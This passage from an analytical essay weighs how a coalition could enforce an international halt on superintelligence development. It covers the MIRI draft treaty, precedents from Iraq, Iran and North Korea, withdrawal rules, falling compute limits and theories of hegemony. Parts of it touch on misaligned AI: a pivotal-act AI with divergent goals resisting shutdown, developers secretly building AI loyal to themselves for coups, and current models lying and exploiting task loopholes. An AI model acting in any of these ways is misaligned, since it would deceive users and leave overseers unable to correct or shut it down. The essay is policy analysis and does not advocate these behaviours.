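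With superintelligence, the penalty for a wrongful attack would work better than the penalty for wrongly blocking one. If an attacker bombed a harmless data centre, reviewers could establish this and punish the attacker. If opponents of an attack protected a project that went on to kill everyone, nobody would be left to hold the review. The threat to opponents could matter only in milder cases, such as when inspectors later found that a project had exceeded the limit without causing harm. A cautious government might therefore see more risk to itself in approving an attack than in blocking one.

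The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose an attacker has to pay three times the price of any chips it wrongly destroys. For a data centre with 10,000 H100s, worth about $300 million, the penalty would be $900 million. A government that was 60 per cent sure of its evidence would expect to lose $360 million by attacking, and one that was 95 per cent sure would expect to lose $45 million. The rule rewards better evidence, but a great power could easily afford either sum. It might care more about losing some of its own chips, or its vote in the next case.

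The need for speed is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because governments could sign the contract and appoint the reviewers years before anyone broke a limit. If an informant then reported a three-day training run, the reviewers would only need to hear the evidence that night.

The philosopher Steven Lee objected in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) that a state must be morally liable to attack before others may attack it, and that it is hard to call a state liable when others merely expect it to do harm. If Lee is right, a fair hearing cannot make such a state liable.

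The coalition of democracies is also an awkward fit for AI because it would leave out China, and no AI limit can work without China. Brookings' *Preventive War a Useful Tool* favours such a coalition as an alternative route, on the grounds that a joint decision by elected governments carries more weight than one government's decision, and adds that a state should hesitate if it cannot persuade its democratic peers. Buchanan and Keohane themselves later became sceptical of letting a coalition of democracies authorise force. They preferred arrangements in which a state chooses in advance which other states may intervene on its territory in a defined emergency. Members of an AI treaty could make such arrangements, but the non-parties that most worry the coalition would not.

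*Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*, by Buchanan and Keohane, sketches a less demanding scheme for American drone strikes. States would set out their decision procedures before any strike and justify each strike publicly afterwards, and an Ombudsperson would investigate and publicise possible abuses. An AI coalition could appoint such a person without amending the UN Charter. The Ombudsperson could embarrass an attacker but not punish it, so the scheme would mainly restrain governments that care about their reputation.

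### Who would command the force

During the Cold War, advocates of general disarmament had to explain what would stop a state from secretly rearming, and some proposed an international army. The American economist Thomas Schelling examined the idea in *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) and warned against expecting an ideal strategy for such a force, since finding one was hard enough for the United States or the Soviet Union. An AI coalition would have much the same job, because every state would give up a dangerous capability and someone would have to deal with the first one to take it up again.

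Schelling assumed that some parliament or diplomatic body would have ultimate authority and some executive would direct the force, but he left open how much freedom the commanders would have. He noted that a distrustful political authority might even appoint generals to command on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion. According to ancient historians, the Romans were using this system at Cannae in 216 BC. The cautious consul refused battle, but the bold one offered it when his day came, and Hannibal destroyed their army.

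Whoever commanded a powerful central force might use it to take control of the coalition. Alternating or sharing command makes this harder but muddles decisions. States have usually preferred to keep their own troops under their own orders. Keohane cites a study of nine countries important to UN operations, none of which ever gave up command of the forces it nominally assigned to the UN. No UN general could have taken over those armies, but the UN also had little control over what they did.

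The MIRI draft would also have members attack with their own forces, so there would be no world army for anyone to take over. But the coalition could not dismiss a reckless commander, who would answer only to a national government.

Schelling also observed that political sensitivity kept NATO from acknowledging and planning for certain contingencies. Soviet and Chinese communists, too, reportedly found it easier to attack each other's policies by complaining about Albania or Yugoslavia. Similarly, a coalition led by the United States and China could plan openly for a small state's defection, but hardly for one by either of them.

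### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After a coalition authorised by the Security Council drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Council's Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. International inspectors would supervise this, and economic sanctions would pressure Iraq to cooperate. The inspectors soon uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme that routine inspections before the war had missed, and they destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons. This is the best evidence from Iraq that intrusive inspections can work, although they took place after Iraq's military defeat.

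Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years and then stopped cooperating. The UN withdrew its staff in December 1998, just before American and British bombing began, so Grant and Keohane are not quite right that Iraq expelled them that year. Iraq then refused to let them back, and nobody could check the sites for four years.

In November 2002 the Council voted unanimously for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply, and inspectors returned. By March 2003 they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had also established that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States, Britain and Spain could not win support for another resolution clearing the way for war. The United States and Britain claimed that earlier resolutions already gave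 them authority, and led an invasion on 20 March. Many governments and most international lawyers disputed that claim.

American investigators later concluded that Iraq had got rid of its banned weapons years earlier. By the time American troops withdrew in 2011, the war and the violence that followed had killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and about 4,500 American soldiers had died. The leaders who had made the false claims faced much milder consequences. Voters re-elected George W. Bush in 2004 and Tony Blair in 2005, and no government imposed sanctions on either country. Grant and Keohane describe the United States as "largely immune from sanctions" in 2003, because it had military power and money and its public did not turn against leaders whom foreigners criticised. France, Germany and Russia could not stop the war, though they could deny it legitimacy.

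In March 2003 the Security Council had good information, since the inspectors were largely right and were reporting in public, but it had no penalty that would hurt the United States. Buchanan and Keohane's scheme would have supplied one in principle, because the United States would have agreed beforehand to a review that it was bound to fail. But the United States would have had to sign the contract first, and the other states would have had to enforce sanctions against the world's largest economy.

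The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted a different consequence, that winning even an American consensus for another preventive war after such a failure would be "close to impossible". If so, the penalty would have fallen on whoever next had a good case for using force. Twenty years later, the United States attacked Iran without waiting for an international consensus.

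### Iran and the upside-down veto

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran. Western negotiators expected that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions, so Resolution 2231 contained a procedure known as the snapback:

1. Any participant in the deal could complain to the Council that Iran was significantly failing to keep its commitments.
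2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted.
3. If it adopted none, the old sanctions returned automatically.

Under the snapback procedure in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, UN sanctions would return after a participant complained of a serious violation, unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, but no member could veto their return. This keeps a great power from protecting an ally, but it does nothing about false complaints. Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, while IAEA inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to it, and in 2020 his government tried to trigger the snapback anyway. The attempt failed because most of the Council held that a state that had left the deal could not use the procedure.

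Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, by which time Iran had gone far beyond the nuclear deal's limits on enriched uranium. In September only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China could not veto this, but they called the move invalid and refused to recognise it, and the procedure could not make them enforce the sanctions.

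An AI coalition could apply this mechanism to chip exports, so that access to chips would lapse after a complaint unless the members voted to continue it. This might work better than it did with Iran, which could still sell oil to China, because only a few countries can supply advanced chips or the machines that make them. To discourage false complaints, the coalition could add Buchanan and Keohane's penalty for accusers who turn out to be wrong.

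Israel and the United States had used force before the snapback began. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that they did not believe Iran was building a bomb, while Israel, which has nuclear weapons itself, said it had to act before Iran could build one. Iran's government reported more than 1,000 deaths, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. The Security Council had not authorised either country's attacks, and neither country faced any international penalty for them.

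The strikes made it harder to judge whether they had been necessary, because Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. The agency could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Iran could fairly quickly have turned into weapons-grade material. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The MIRI draft would forbid an attacker from using force to overthrow a government, but the Iranian case gives little reason to expect an attacker's partners to enforce such a rule.

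An air strike on a data centre could destroy the evidence of whether a training run had passed 10^24 FLOP, because that evidence would be on the computers the coalition was trying to wreck. The world learned the truth about Iraq's alleged weapons because the invaders occupied the country and searched it. After a single night's bombing, reviewers might have only power records, satellite images and the word of the surviving staff. A coalition that took review seriously could require its members to deposit their evidence with a neutral body before they attacked, so that they could not embellish it afterwards.

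### A council that judges its own members

The Executive Council could hardly convict the United States or China, since each has a veto, but the two could still watch each other. Grant and Keohane say that officials in informal networks between governments restrain one another only while their interests differ, and are otherwise likely to collude against outsiders. Washington and Beijing would have strong reason to expose each other's secret data centres, but much less reason to defend a third country that both preferred to keep weak.

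Even after exposure, the Council could not penalise either power. The injured side could threaten to leave the agreement or restart its own programme, and that might well be enough to restrain the other. In Grant and Keohane's terms, this would be coercion between rivals, of the kind that restrained European states in the nineteenth century. A small member with no such threat to make could not use it.

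Scher and colleagues defend the small council because the coalition can respond faster to changes in technology if fewer states must approve a change. Keohane agrees that accountability reduces efficiency and that an institution can have too much accountability. But the coalition could keep the two-state council for technical decisions and let outsiders review attacks, since a review does not have to finish before a training run does.

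### Watching researchers

The enforcers would also have power over people in their own countries. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could use several parts of their plan for authoritarian ends, including concentrating chips in registered sites, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. A police force with a list of every capable AI researcher, and a legal reason to question them and find out where they work, could use the list against dissidents.

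Scher and colleagues want the coalition to monitor researchers partly so that it can avoid monitoring everyone else. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to lower its limit on unregistered chips at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about one chip in two and a half years, because 3^2.5 is roughly 16. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to stop. Restricting those people's work would spare everyone else from monitoring, if the restrictions held.

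Proponents of coalition enforcement suggest three safeguards: several states would share control, the law would define the enforcers' powers narrowly, and the enforcers would have to be open about how they used those powers. They also note that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. That precedent is not very reassuring, since critics of the plan are worried about extensive surveillance.

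Shared control would guard against only some abuses. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would be looking for forbidden training runs. If the chips were running an existing model that read citizens' messages for the police, the inspector would find nothing to report. Each government would also need the other to stay in the agreement, which gives it a reason not to complain about the other's repression.

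### Whether racing would concentrate power more

Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism by comparing their plan with the current path. Without an agreement, they expect a private company, perhaps with government help, to build the first superintelligence under little public oversight. If its builders could control it, one to ten people might hold economic and military power that nobody could resist. A halt would give governments time to prepare institutions that could prevent this.

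The reply assumes that someone could control a superintelligence, which its proponents doubt. Suppose the winner of a race had a 10 per cent chance of controlling it, and half of the winners who did so became tyrants. Racing would then carry a 5 per cent risk of tyranny by this route, and a treaty that gave governments new surveillance powers for several decades might carry as much. Racing would still be far worse overall, because of the 90 per cent chance that nobody controlled the AI. If the chance of control were 80 per cent, the risk of tyranny from racing would be 40 per cent, and the reply would be very strong. The reply should therefore be most persuasive to readers who worry least about AI escaping control.

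Research on AI-enabled coups gives the reply better support. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argued that AI could make it easier to seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse, but a leader could replace them with obedient AI systems. They also warned that developers could secretly make AI systems loyal to themselves, and that a small group might keep the most useful AI abilities to itself.

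These coups don't require superintelligence. An AI as good as a skilled hacker, planner or officer might be enough, so a race could produce a tyrant well before anyone lost control of AI. The MIRI draft aims to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, which would probably also prevent the most alarming of these coups. On this evidence, Scher and colleagues are probably right that an unregulated race is the greater danger to political freedom.

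Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend measures that need no worldwide halt, such as checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and making sure that no small group has sole access to the strongest ones. The MIRI plan would have a smaller advantage over a world that adopted these measures than over an unregulated race. The plan would also put the world's large chip clusters in places that governments had registered, which would help a head of government planning a coup with existing models.

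### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Since people are unreliable judges of their own governments, some lawyers want to build limits into the AI systems that governments use. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. A government that wanted to cheat would have to do so without its agents' help. The rules could forbid agents to assist a coup or push a government towards a pre-emptive attack. The proposal does not address private companies' agents.

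The agent's refusal would be a check in Grant and Keohane's terms, because it would come before any harm occurred. It would not provide a judge or a penalty if the agent misread the treaty. The article argues that international law should fill this gap by treating the agents' actions as those of the state that deploys them. Agents could apply the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties, or states could write special rules and set up a tribunal to settle disputes.

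AI agents built to follow the treaty would be most useful to a coalition if they restrained its enforcers. A military planning agent, for example, might refuse to prepare a strike on a data centre until the Executive Council had approved it. This would close a gap in the MIRI draft, which lets any member attack on its own evidence. But two governments could amend the treaty, and the agents would then follow the amended version.

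The technical problem is as serious. *Treaty-Following AI* makes its scheme conditional on methods that do not yet fully exist, and Scher and colleagues point out that current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent this. Other states would need proof that a government was using treaty-following agents for its sensitive work and had no other agents in reserve. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that such agents could make intrusive monitoring less necessary, but inspectors would have to examine a rival's military computers to get that proof.

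## Whether either can be undone

Even a fair review of a wrongful attack achieves little if nobody can repair the harm. Reversing a halt on AI could mean replacing the hardware, lifting the limit, taking power away from the enforcer or correcting a mistaken judgement that some project was dangerous. Supporters of a treaty often think reversibility favours them, since governments can repeal a treaty, while a laboratory that had reshaped the world with a powerful AI could not take its act back. That contrast is too simple because it doesn't separate these kinds of reversal.

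| What people might want to reverse | After a laboratory's pivotal act | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to hardware | Factories could make new chips if the laboratory let them | Factories could make new chips if the coalition let them |
| The limit on AI | The laboratory could lift it at any time | The United States and China would both have to agree |
| The enforcer's power | Somebody would have to switch off the AI or take control of it | Governments could leave, or stop funding the coalition |
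| A mistaken judgement | The laboratory would have to admit its error | The Executive Council could condemn an attack, but the draft provides no compensation |

### Chips, enforcers and mistakes

Hardware is the easiest loss to reverse. A government that lost 10,000 H100s could replace them for about $300 million at 2025 prices, if the enforcer allowed it. Rebuilding would take much longer if the enforcer had also destroyed the factories, and any deaths from a strike would be permanent.

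The AI that destroyed the chips may be harder to remove than the damage is to repair. Because people could make new chips, the laboratory would have to keep its AI running, or at least ready, for as long as it wanted the halt to last. If the AI's goals differed from its makers', it would have reason to stop them from switching it off. Even if the AI were obedient, the laboratory's leaders would have a strong personal reason to leave it on, because they would have broken the laws of nearly every country and the AI would be their only protection from arrest.

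A coalition would enforce its limits through officials, inspectors and armed forces, which governments know how to disband, though they often do it slowly. During the Cold War, Western countries used a body called CoCom to restrict exports of sensitive technology to the communist bloc. They kept it going for more than two years after the Soviet Union broke up, and later replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had more members. An AI coalition might continue even longer after it was no longer needed, because its leading members would also control who could buy the machines that make advanced chips.

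Mistakes about danger are hard to correct under either arrangement, and a fatal one might leave nobody alive to correct it. An overestimate of the danger of superintelligence in general would be hard even to discover, because during a halt nobody would build the system that could reveal the error.

Supporters of a halt often argue that AI development can always resume later, whereas building a hostile superintelligence can't be undone. This is a good argument if the halt can end, and that depends on what the enforcer would do once the immediate danger had passed.

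### Soares on handing back the future

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, writes that he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. He doesn't expect one, and he thinks committees would do the job badly, so he expects that a small group will have to carry out a pivotal act. He thinks the group should end the danger, then stop steering and leave the larger questions about humanity's future to some process that lets moral views develop. He writes that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent 2,000 years ago, and he thinks the same would be true of any modern society.

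Soares gives several reasons to expect restraint. With no risk of somebody destroying the world tomorrow, people could take their time. A group able to solve alignment would have to be unusually competent and sane, and he expects such people to want to share the decision. He thinks most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals. As far as he knows, all the serious alignment researchers are trying to avoid imposing their own values.

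The prediction that a group would hand over control after a unilateral pivotal act depends on its members' character, and nothing would hold them to it. The person in control might be a chief executive or a general whom no alignment researcher chose. Solving alignment takes technical skill, which both generous and domineering people can have. Even a well-meaning group might keep postponing the handover because no process looked trustworthy enough. Under a treaty, members could at least accuse one another of breaking a written promise.

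Some readers also objected that no neutral process exists. India would have over 100,000 times as much weight as Tuvalu in a vote that counted every person equally, but the same weight in one that counted every country equally, so whoever picks the procedure influences the result. Defenders of the essay replied that Soares only wanted to stop the AI's operators from favouring their own values over other people's. The objection doesn't defeat that more modest aim, but the operators would still have to choose between the two votes.

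Other alignment researchers doubt that the group would have as much time as Soares assumes. An AI that shut down every rival project would remove outside pressure, but the group could still face internal pressure, for example if it feared losing control of its own AI. The group might then have to settle the most important questions about the future in a hurry.

A promise of restraint would also matter before the act. Guest (2026) considers how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, because adversaries who feared this might take extreme preventive action first. The paper draws on research into how states make credible promises. A laboratory planning a pivotal act would face the same problem and have more trouble making a believable promise, since it has no treaties, allies or legislature to bind it.

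It would probably be too late to negotiate afterwards. In one scenario in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, the major powers make no deals about the world after AGI before one of them pulls ahead. The leader then has no reason to negotiate, and the others get nothing. To rely on the restraint Soares describes, the other parties need to secure it while they can still refuse something the winner wants.

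### Who would declare the halt over

The draft agreement has no expiry date. In the explanation that accompanies it, Scher and colleagues write that the conditions for lifting the limits may include:

- a strong field of alignment research with a record, over years, of solving its problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
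- a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution.

World leaders might also want progress on unemployment, concentration of power and stability between states. The agreement's articles contain none of these conditions, and no article assigns anyone to decide whether the world has met them. The draft is more precise about when an attack must end.

By default, the Executive Council would decide when to end the halt, and either the United States or China could keep it going indefinitely. The drafters count this as a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. They also argue that preparing for a long halt leaves leaders free to choose a shorter one later, but leaders could do so only if every Council member agreed. If the Council grew to five members and each independently had a 70 per cent chance of agreeing that the conditions were met, the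 chance of all five agreeing would be 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. A larger Council would make both a reckless early end and a justified one less likely.

Every plausible judge of whether to end the halt would have an interest in the decision. Whichever great power expected to lose the race after the halt would want to prolong it. The Technical Body's staff would understand the evidence best, but many of them would lose their jobs if the halt ended, and the Council could dismiss their Director-General. Alignment researchers would know the science, but ending the halt might open up the most exciting work of their careers. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a public statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for it. Those conditions would give scientists and the public a part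 in the decision, but someone would still have to judge whether scientists had reached a consensus.

The evidence would be hard to collect because researchers would have to show that their methods work on a superintelligence without building one. The Technical Body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the limit of 10^24 FLOP, to let them test these methods on somewhat stronger models. But a more convincing test would require a model closer to what the treaty forbids.

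The fourth condition also means that ending the halt might not end the coalition. If its members supervised the only project allowed to build superintelligence, they would have more power after lifting the limit than they had while enforcing it. The draft requires a conference of all members every three years to review the agreement, but it gives the conference no power to dissolve the Council or transfer its authority.

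### Leaving the agreement

A member that disliked the halt could withdraw from the treaty instead of waiting for the halt to end. If members can leave freely, the halt is fragile. For example, if the United States and China each had a 2 per cent chance of leaving in any given year, the chance that both would still be members after 20 years would be 0.98^40, or about 45 per cent. Attacking any member that left would make the halt stronger, but a member's continued presence would then no longer show that it agrees.

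The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) follows the first course. Article X, reproduced in the American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, lets a party leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*, the notice period was meant to give the Council time to deal with a withdrawal that threatened peace.

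North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1993 it gave three months' notice of withdrawal, but suspended it one day before it took effect, during talks with the United States. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed it had only one more day to wait. As *NPT Withdrawal* points out, this left the Security Council a single day to respond.

Counting a fresh three months would have moved the date of North Korea's withdrawal to 10 April. That day also passed without a response, because China and Russia had blocked a Security Council statement that the United States wanted, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. North Korea said American threats had forced it to leave. In a commentary on 29 March, nine days after the invasion of Iraq began, its ruling party wrote of the need to avoid "the miserable fate of Iraq". The invasion thus gave North Korea a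 better argument for leaving the arms treaty.

The Acronym Institute also notes that the treaty's other members had no authority of their own to act when the Council did nothing. The Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's nuclear tests in 2006 and 2009, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010), but by then North Korea already had the bomb. It has now tested six, and its UN envoy has said that the treaty does not bind it and that outside pressure will not change its nuclear status, according to the South China Morning Post's *North Korea says nuclear status ‘will not change’ despite external pressure*.

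The MIRI draft borrows the NPT's phrase about supreme interests, but it makes leaving much harder by requiring a year's notice and the surrender of chips. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond anything they could readily find in the withdrawal clauses of earlier treaties. They cite the 2006 sanctions as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but those sanctions did not authorise military force.

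A longer notice period helps only if the departing state cooperates. If it kept 10,000 H100s running for all 12 months, at the speed assumed in the three-day example, it could perform about 1.3×10^26 operations, roughly 126 times the draft's limit. The coalition would have to decide within days whether the state was handing over its chips or using them.

The draft tries to avoid the dilemma by treating a state that has left like any other non-party, so on paper leaving does not increase the risk of attack. But the state loses access to chips. A small country that wanted only medical AI would probably stay to keep that access, a choice roughly like that of a customer under contract with a monopoly.

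The threat of force means little to the strongest members of a coalition. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban a class of nuclear missiles indefinitely. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits. No country attacked either of them in response. Under an AI treaty, the United States and China could probably also leave whenever they judged it worthwhile, while weaker members would have to consider what those two might do to them if they left.

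Two changes could ease the problem. One is to give the treaty a fixed term, as the NPT had when it came into force in 1970. After 25 years, its members decided to extend it indefinitely, which gave them a second chance to consent. Members of an AI treaty might stockpile chips before it expired, but the draft already includes a possible defence by letting the Council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year.

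The other change is to use chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. If a member left, the others could let its licences lapse. They could renew them once the dispute was over or if the accusation proved false, whereas they could not undo a missile strike or a switch that permanently disables a chip. A coalition that worried about its own mistakes should therefore prefer licences. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop chip controls that a competent state could not secretly defeat.

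### A limit that has to keep falling

A halt would also change while it lasted. A fixed limit on computation restricts what AI can do only if the algorithms stay the same. With the threefold yearly fall in necessary computation that Scher and colleagues assume, holding the same line after *t* years would require a limit of:

10^24 ÷ 3^*t* FLOP.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, matching a model trained with 10^24 operations would take about 4×10^21 after five years. That figure would fall below 10^22, the level at which the draft begins to require permission, after about four years and two months. Somebody could then train a model as capable as those the treaty banned at the start without telling anyone.

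The next table shows how long it would take to train a model as capable as one at the original limit. It assumes 4×10^14 useful operations per second for each H100, as in the three-day example, and a third of that for an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that Nvidia released in 2022. It does not account for memory limits, which would slow the RTX 4090 further.

| Years since the halt began | Limit that holds the same line (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one gaming card |
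|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years | 238 years |
| 2 | 1.1×10^23 | 201 days | 26 years |
| 5 | 4.1×10^21 | 7 days | 1 year |
| 8 | 1.5×10^20 | 7 hours | 13 days |
| 10 | 1.7×10^19 | 44 minutes | 1.5 days |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the slow end, the limit would be about 5×10^22 after five years and would reach the monitoring level after nearly eight years. At the fast end, it would be about 2×10^20 after five years and would reach that level in under three. The estimate covers only the first stage of training, so it misses improvements developers have since made in the later stages. All these figures apply only if research continues as before.

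The draft's ban on research could prevent this without stopping all progress. If it cut the yearly improvement from threefold to about 26 per cent, the limit would take 20 years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22, because 1.26^20 is about 100. But progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with cutting the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. Three advances of that size would more than use up the hundredfold margin, and Scher and colleagues warn that they might come with little warning.

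A ban on research would also tend to spread. The draft forbids members to teach, publish or fund prohibited research. It also lets the coalition extend the ban to other approaches to AI that seem likely to lead to superintelligence, and its examples include brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain. If the coalition added connectomics, a neuroscientist who had never trained a language model could need a foreign official's permission to publish.

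If the ban failed, the coalition would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. A commenter on *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* argued that an ordinary personal computer would eventually be enough to train an AI that could destroy the world. Another accepted that individuals might one day be able to do this, and thought that governments should respond as they have to other dangerous technologies, starting with an agreement between the major states, then non-proliferation treaties, then surveillance and bans for companies and individuals. On this account, a coalition that began by inspecting a few hundred data centres could end up inspecting computers in people's homes, which none of the original treaty's signatories had agreed to.

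A laboratory's pivotal act would face the same pressure to expand. An AI that destroyed only data-centre chips would soon have to destroy gaming cards, and later laptops. The AI might be able to monitor all these devices cheaply, whereas a coalition would need so many inspectors that its members might refuse to pay. Their refusal would protect people's privacy but leave gaps in the halt.

The coalition could raise or lower its limit as often as it liked, but it could not undo the discovery of a better algorithm. If governments suspended the research ban for one year, researchers working at the old pace would cut the computation needed for a dangerous model to a third of its previous level, and restoring the ban would not reverse that reduction.

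## Whether lasting enforcement needs a single dominant power

A halt that gets stricter every year needs an enforcer that lasts for decades. Several well-known arguments in political theory imply that only a single dominant power can last that long, because equal powers eventually cheat one another or stop contributing. If these arguments are right, an enforcing coalition either collapses or comes under the rule of a hegemon, and a treaty differs from a pivotal act mainly in how the eventual ruler comes to power.

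### Why equals might fail

Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Suppose two enemies agree to disarm. Whoever disarms first risks being attacked, so neither wants to go first, even if both sincerely want peace. A ruler who would punish either of them for cheating removes that risk. The United States and China have no such ruler, so by this reasoning each would sign an AI halt and then keep a secret project in case the other had one.

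Hobbes argued that individuals need a common ruler, but he did not extend this argument to states. He thought that although kings always face one another with forts, guns and spies, their subjects could still work and live reasonably well. Individuals need a ruler more urgently because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with help from others. States have usually been much harder to destroy. Someone who thinks a small laboratory could destroy a great power with a superintelligence has reason to extend Hobbes's argument to states.

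Hobbes also answered the "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever that pays. Such a person can stay in a group only while the others fail to notice, and nobody can count on that. This argument relies on reputation and doesn't need a ruler to punish people who break promises. Game theorists later expressed it mathematically.

Economists made a similar case for a dominant power, based on cost instead of fear. Charles Kindleberger, an American historian of the Great Depression, concluded that a stable world economy needs "one stabilizer". Other scholars developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that states cooperate well when one of them is much stronger than the rest. According to *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008), the theory drew on two cases, late Victorian Britain and the United States around 1950. In both periods, one state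 was dominant and trade was unusually open.

The theory depends on the idea of a public good, a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it. A world without hostile superintelligence is an example. A country that spends nothing on finding secret data centres is as safe as one that spends billions, so each would like the others to pay. MIRI expects this problem in its own coalition, especially among small countries, for which monitoring outsiders is expensive relative to their economies. But a very large state may receive so much of the benefit that it will pay for everything itself. Keohane (1982) points out in *The Demand for International Regimes* that large actors have more reason both to supply such goods and to organise others to supply them.

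The political scientist Duncan Snidal divides hegemonic stability theory into a benevolent and a coercive version (Snidal, in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*). A benevolent hegemon would inspect the world's data centres at its own expense and let other states share the benefits. A coercive hegemon would force them to obey and contribute. Evidence that states benefit from a benevolent hegemon does not show that they would benefit from a coercive one.

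### Bostrom's singleton and the vulnerable world

Bostrom's case for a singleton also begins with problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its territory, including taxes. The coalition in the MIRI draft would not qualify, because it would control chips but not taxes and could not prevent the United States or China from leaving.

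A singleton does not have to be a government. Bostrom thinks a moral code could become one if its followers favoured one another and could detect breaches. Outsiders would then gain by adopting the code, and eventually everyone would adopt it. A treaty whose members sell chips only to one another would spread in a similar way, though it would govern far less of people's lives.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points partly to the growth of human societies from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international organisations. That trend is weak evidence for a single ruler, since the number of sovereign states has risen greatly since 1945. He also warns that a bad singleton might use surveillance to stay in power forever. A badly governed country may lose out to its competitors, its people may emigrate, and reformers can copy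 its neighbours, but none of this could help the inhabitants of a bad singleton.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would fail because somebody would eventually leak or rediscover the method. Governments would have to confiscate glass and watch everyone. Bostrom's hypothesis is that some future technology will similarly devastate civilisation unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

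- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups before they act.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Better preventive policing would change the first feature, and effective global governance would change the second. As long as training a dangerous AI takes thousands of chips, global governance matters most, because the main concern is governments and large companies. If a home computer became enough to train one, the world would also need preventive policing in every country. Bostrom writes that one state could then endanger everyone by refusing to police its own people, even if it refused out of respect for their privacy.

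Bostrom's paper presents a single dominant power as one possible solution, not the only one, though people sometimes cite it as an argument for such a power. He writes that, so far as his hypothesis goes, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency. He also thinks narrower measures could protect against particular technologies. For instance, governments might allow only a few closely monitored companies to make DNA for everyone else. The equivalent for AI would be control of advanced chips.

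He gives no overall verdict on global governance, and he warns that a captured world government could end political progress. His better argument for a single dominant power is that, if it already existed, it could act within days. Negotiators need years to explain a danger, answer objections and set up institutions, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind.

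### An atomic authority or an ultimatum

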